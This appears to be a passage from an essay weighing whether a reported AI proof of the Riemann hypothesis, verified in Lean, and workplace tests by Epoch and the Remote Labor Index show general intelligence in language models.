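Claude is also much less specialised than Deep Blue, since it can write software or draft a letter. Even within mathematics, the Riemann proof is unusually wide-ranging. Zador used a program to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered 12, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. These figures are rough, because the program relied on the names of files and results, and a very long proof has more chances to draw on other fields. But they fit what mathematicians have been saying about proofs found with AI.

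### What the critics can still say

Before the Riemann proof, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discussed AI's success on problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They were not impressed, since some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them, and AI had solved these by quickly searching and recombining known techniques.

The first reason doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians tried and failed to prove. The claim that models struggle with long chains of reasoning also looks out of date, at least for mathematics.

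The second reason may still be accurate as a description. Zador says that, as far as anyone can tell so far, the proof didn't need a new kind of mathematics. But people also do most mathematics by recombining known techniques, and nobody had found the right combination in this case. If a parrot is something that must fail at truly new problems, Claude isn't one. Aaronson called the models "stochastic parrots" in his title as a joke, and added a note saying so for readers who were offended on the models' behalf.

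The strongest remaining objection is that models' success in mathematics depends on automatic checking. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can make a great many mistakes and discard them. Marcus notes that Alpöge and Claude also relied on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of computer-checked mathematics that people had built up over years. Business and medicine have nothing like it. Aaronson reports that people have withdrawn several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but none that had one. That suggests models still make serious mistakes in mathematics, and that some get through when Lean isn't used.

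Lean only checks answers, so it doesn't explain how Claude found the right steps, but Claude's use of it limits what we can infer from the proof. The proof is excellent evidence that Claude can find very difficult answers when it can check them, and much weaker evidence that it has good judgement when it can't. Yudkowsky draws a far more alarming conclusion than Marcus but describes nearly the same limit, since he expects the methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test".

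### A theorem without an explanation

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think a proof should give people understanding, and they point out that for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then check the proof for themselves and use its ideas elsewhere. A formal proof spells out every inference so that a computer can check it, but people may learn nothing from it except that the theorem is true.

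So far, the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has given mathematicians little insight. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein has used AI to write a 265-page guide, but it still depends on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Some of the difficulty is unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted to making the proof longer than it had to be because he found big numbers funny. Five days after the announcement, there was a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein's checks also confirmed.

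This is a good argument about what mathematicians should value, but it has little bearing on Claude's intelligence. Whoever found a proof may understand it even if other people don't. A chess table can contain a win that nobody understands, and the table doesn't understand it either. Claude's case is harder to judge. We could ask it to explain the main idea, say which assumptions it could drop, or adapt the method to a related problem, as an examiner would ask a student. The method also proved a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions, which is an encouraging sign.

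In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a conversation less than a week after the announcement, in which a fellow researcher told him that AI can't be truly creative because it has never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström sees this as moving the goalposts. He also says AI could hardly have met the new standard yet, because a question takes years to become famous and models have been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year.

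He is right about this standard, though asking good questions is a different skill from answering them. A fairer test would be whether experts choose to work on a question without knowing where it came from. Such a test could give a result in months.

People can also read too much into the proof, because the things they find hardest aren't always the hardest for machines, as chess showed. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". It may be the most difficult for us, but people once said much the same about chess.

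### Ordinary work

If a person could prove the Riemann hypothesis, we would expect them to manage most office jobs after some training. The research group Epoch AI has tested whether the same holds for language models by giving them its own work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

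Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

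We would expect these weaknesses if models do best when they can check their answers, because no program can check a judgment about which finding matters most. The weaknesses also give some support to Häggström's colleague, since choosing a good idea to pursue is part of asking a good question. But the test is small, and Epoch both wrote the tasks and set the standard. A capable new employee might also fall short of that standard in the first week.

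The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

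The best model still fails on most of the projects, but they come from many trades, and an architect who tried to do them all would probably fail at the animation. Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people, and by that comparison a score of 41.3 per cent is impressive. It is also about 16 times the best score of a year earlier, so any claim about what models can't do at work may soon be out of date.

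Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why benchmarks overstate how well models do at work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and use forecasts of small productivity gains as evidence against general intelligence in models. That evidence is weak, because a company may be slow to use an intelligent system, just as it may waste an intelligent employee.

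*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) suggests calling models like Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Mollick, who studies how people use AI, defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and thinks Fable almost meets that definition. Fable often performs at an expert's level and sometimes well below a person's, but the gaps no longer come from simple errors, so they are harder to describe.

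This unevenness is the main difficulty for the argument from breadth. Human abilities tend to go together, so a person's successes are a guide to their untested abilities. Language models' benchmark scores also tend to go together, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had almost the same benchmark results and were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. Chen and colleagues can reasonably say that these models have a great deal of general ability, but an employer still has to try a model on a particular job to find out whether it can do it.
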